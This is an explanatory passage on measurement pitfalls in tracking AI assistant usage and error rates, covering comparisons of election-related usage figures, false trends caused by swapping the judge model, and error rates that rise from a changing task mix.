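Tracking a rate over time is useful only if the method stays the same. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5 percent of use for most of that year and just over 1 percent in the weeks before the American election. The October 2026 rate of 0.51 percent is about half that peak, but this doesn't show that interest halved, because the 2024 figures include businesses' use of Claude through its programming interface and cover a presidential election. The two analyses may also define the category differently, which can change the rate a great deal. In the 2026 sample, the broader category of politics, public policy and social issues was 11 times as large as elections and voting.

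A new judge can create a false trend too. To detect this, the analyst can run the new judge on some of the old transcripts:

| | September transcripts | October transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 2.0% | – |
| New judge | 2.9% | 3.1% |

The published error rate rises from 2.0 to 3.1 percent, but 0.9 points of the increase come from the new judge and only 0.2 from the transcripts. The same check works after a change to the judge's prompt or to the list of categories. For example, adding the category "unclear explanation" might move cases out of "small error" and make errors seem to fall. The check doesn't work when an update to the assistant changes how often the judge is wrong. That case requires fresh human labels.

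Even a correct rate can rise without any change in the assistant. Suppose that it makes errors in 2 percent of ordinary chats and 10 percent of coding tasks, and that coding grows from 10 to 40 percent of use:

before: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 percent

after: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percent

Users run into errors almost twice as often, but the assistant is no worse at either task. Reporting the error rate separately for chats and coding would show this. Running every version of the assistant on the same tasks would too, since the mix of users can't affect the result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes fixed tests of this kind alongside monitoring in use.
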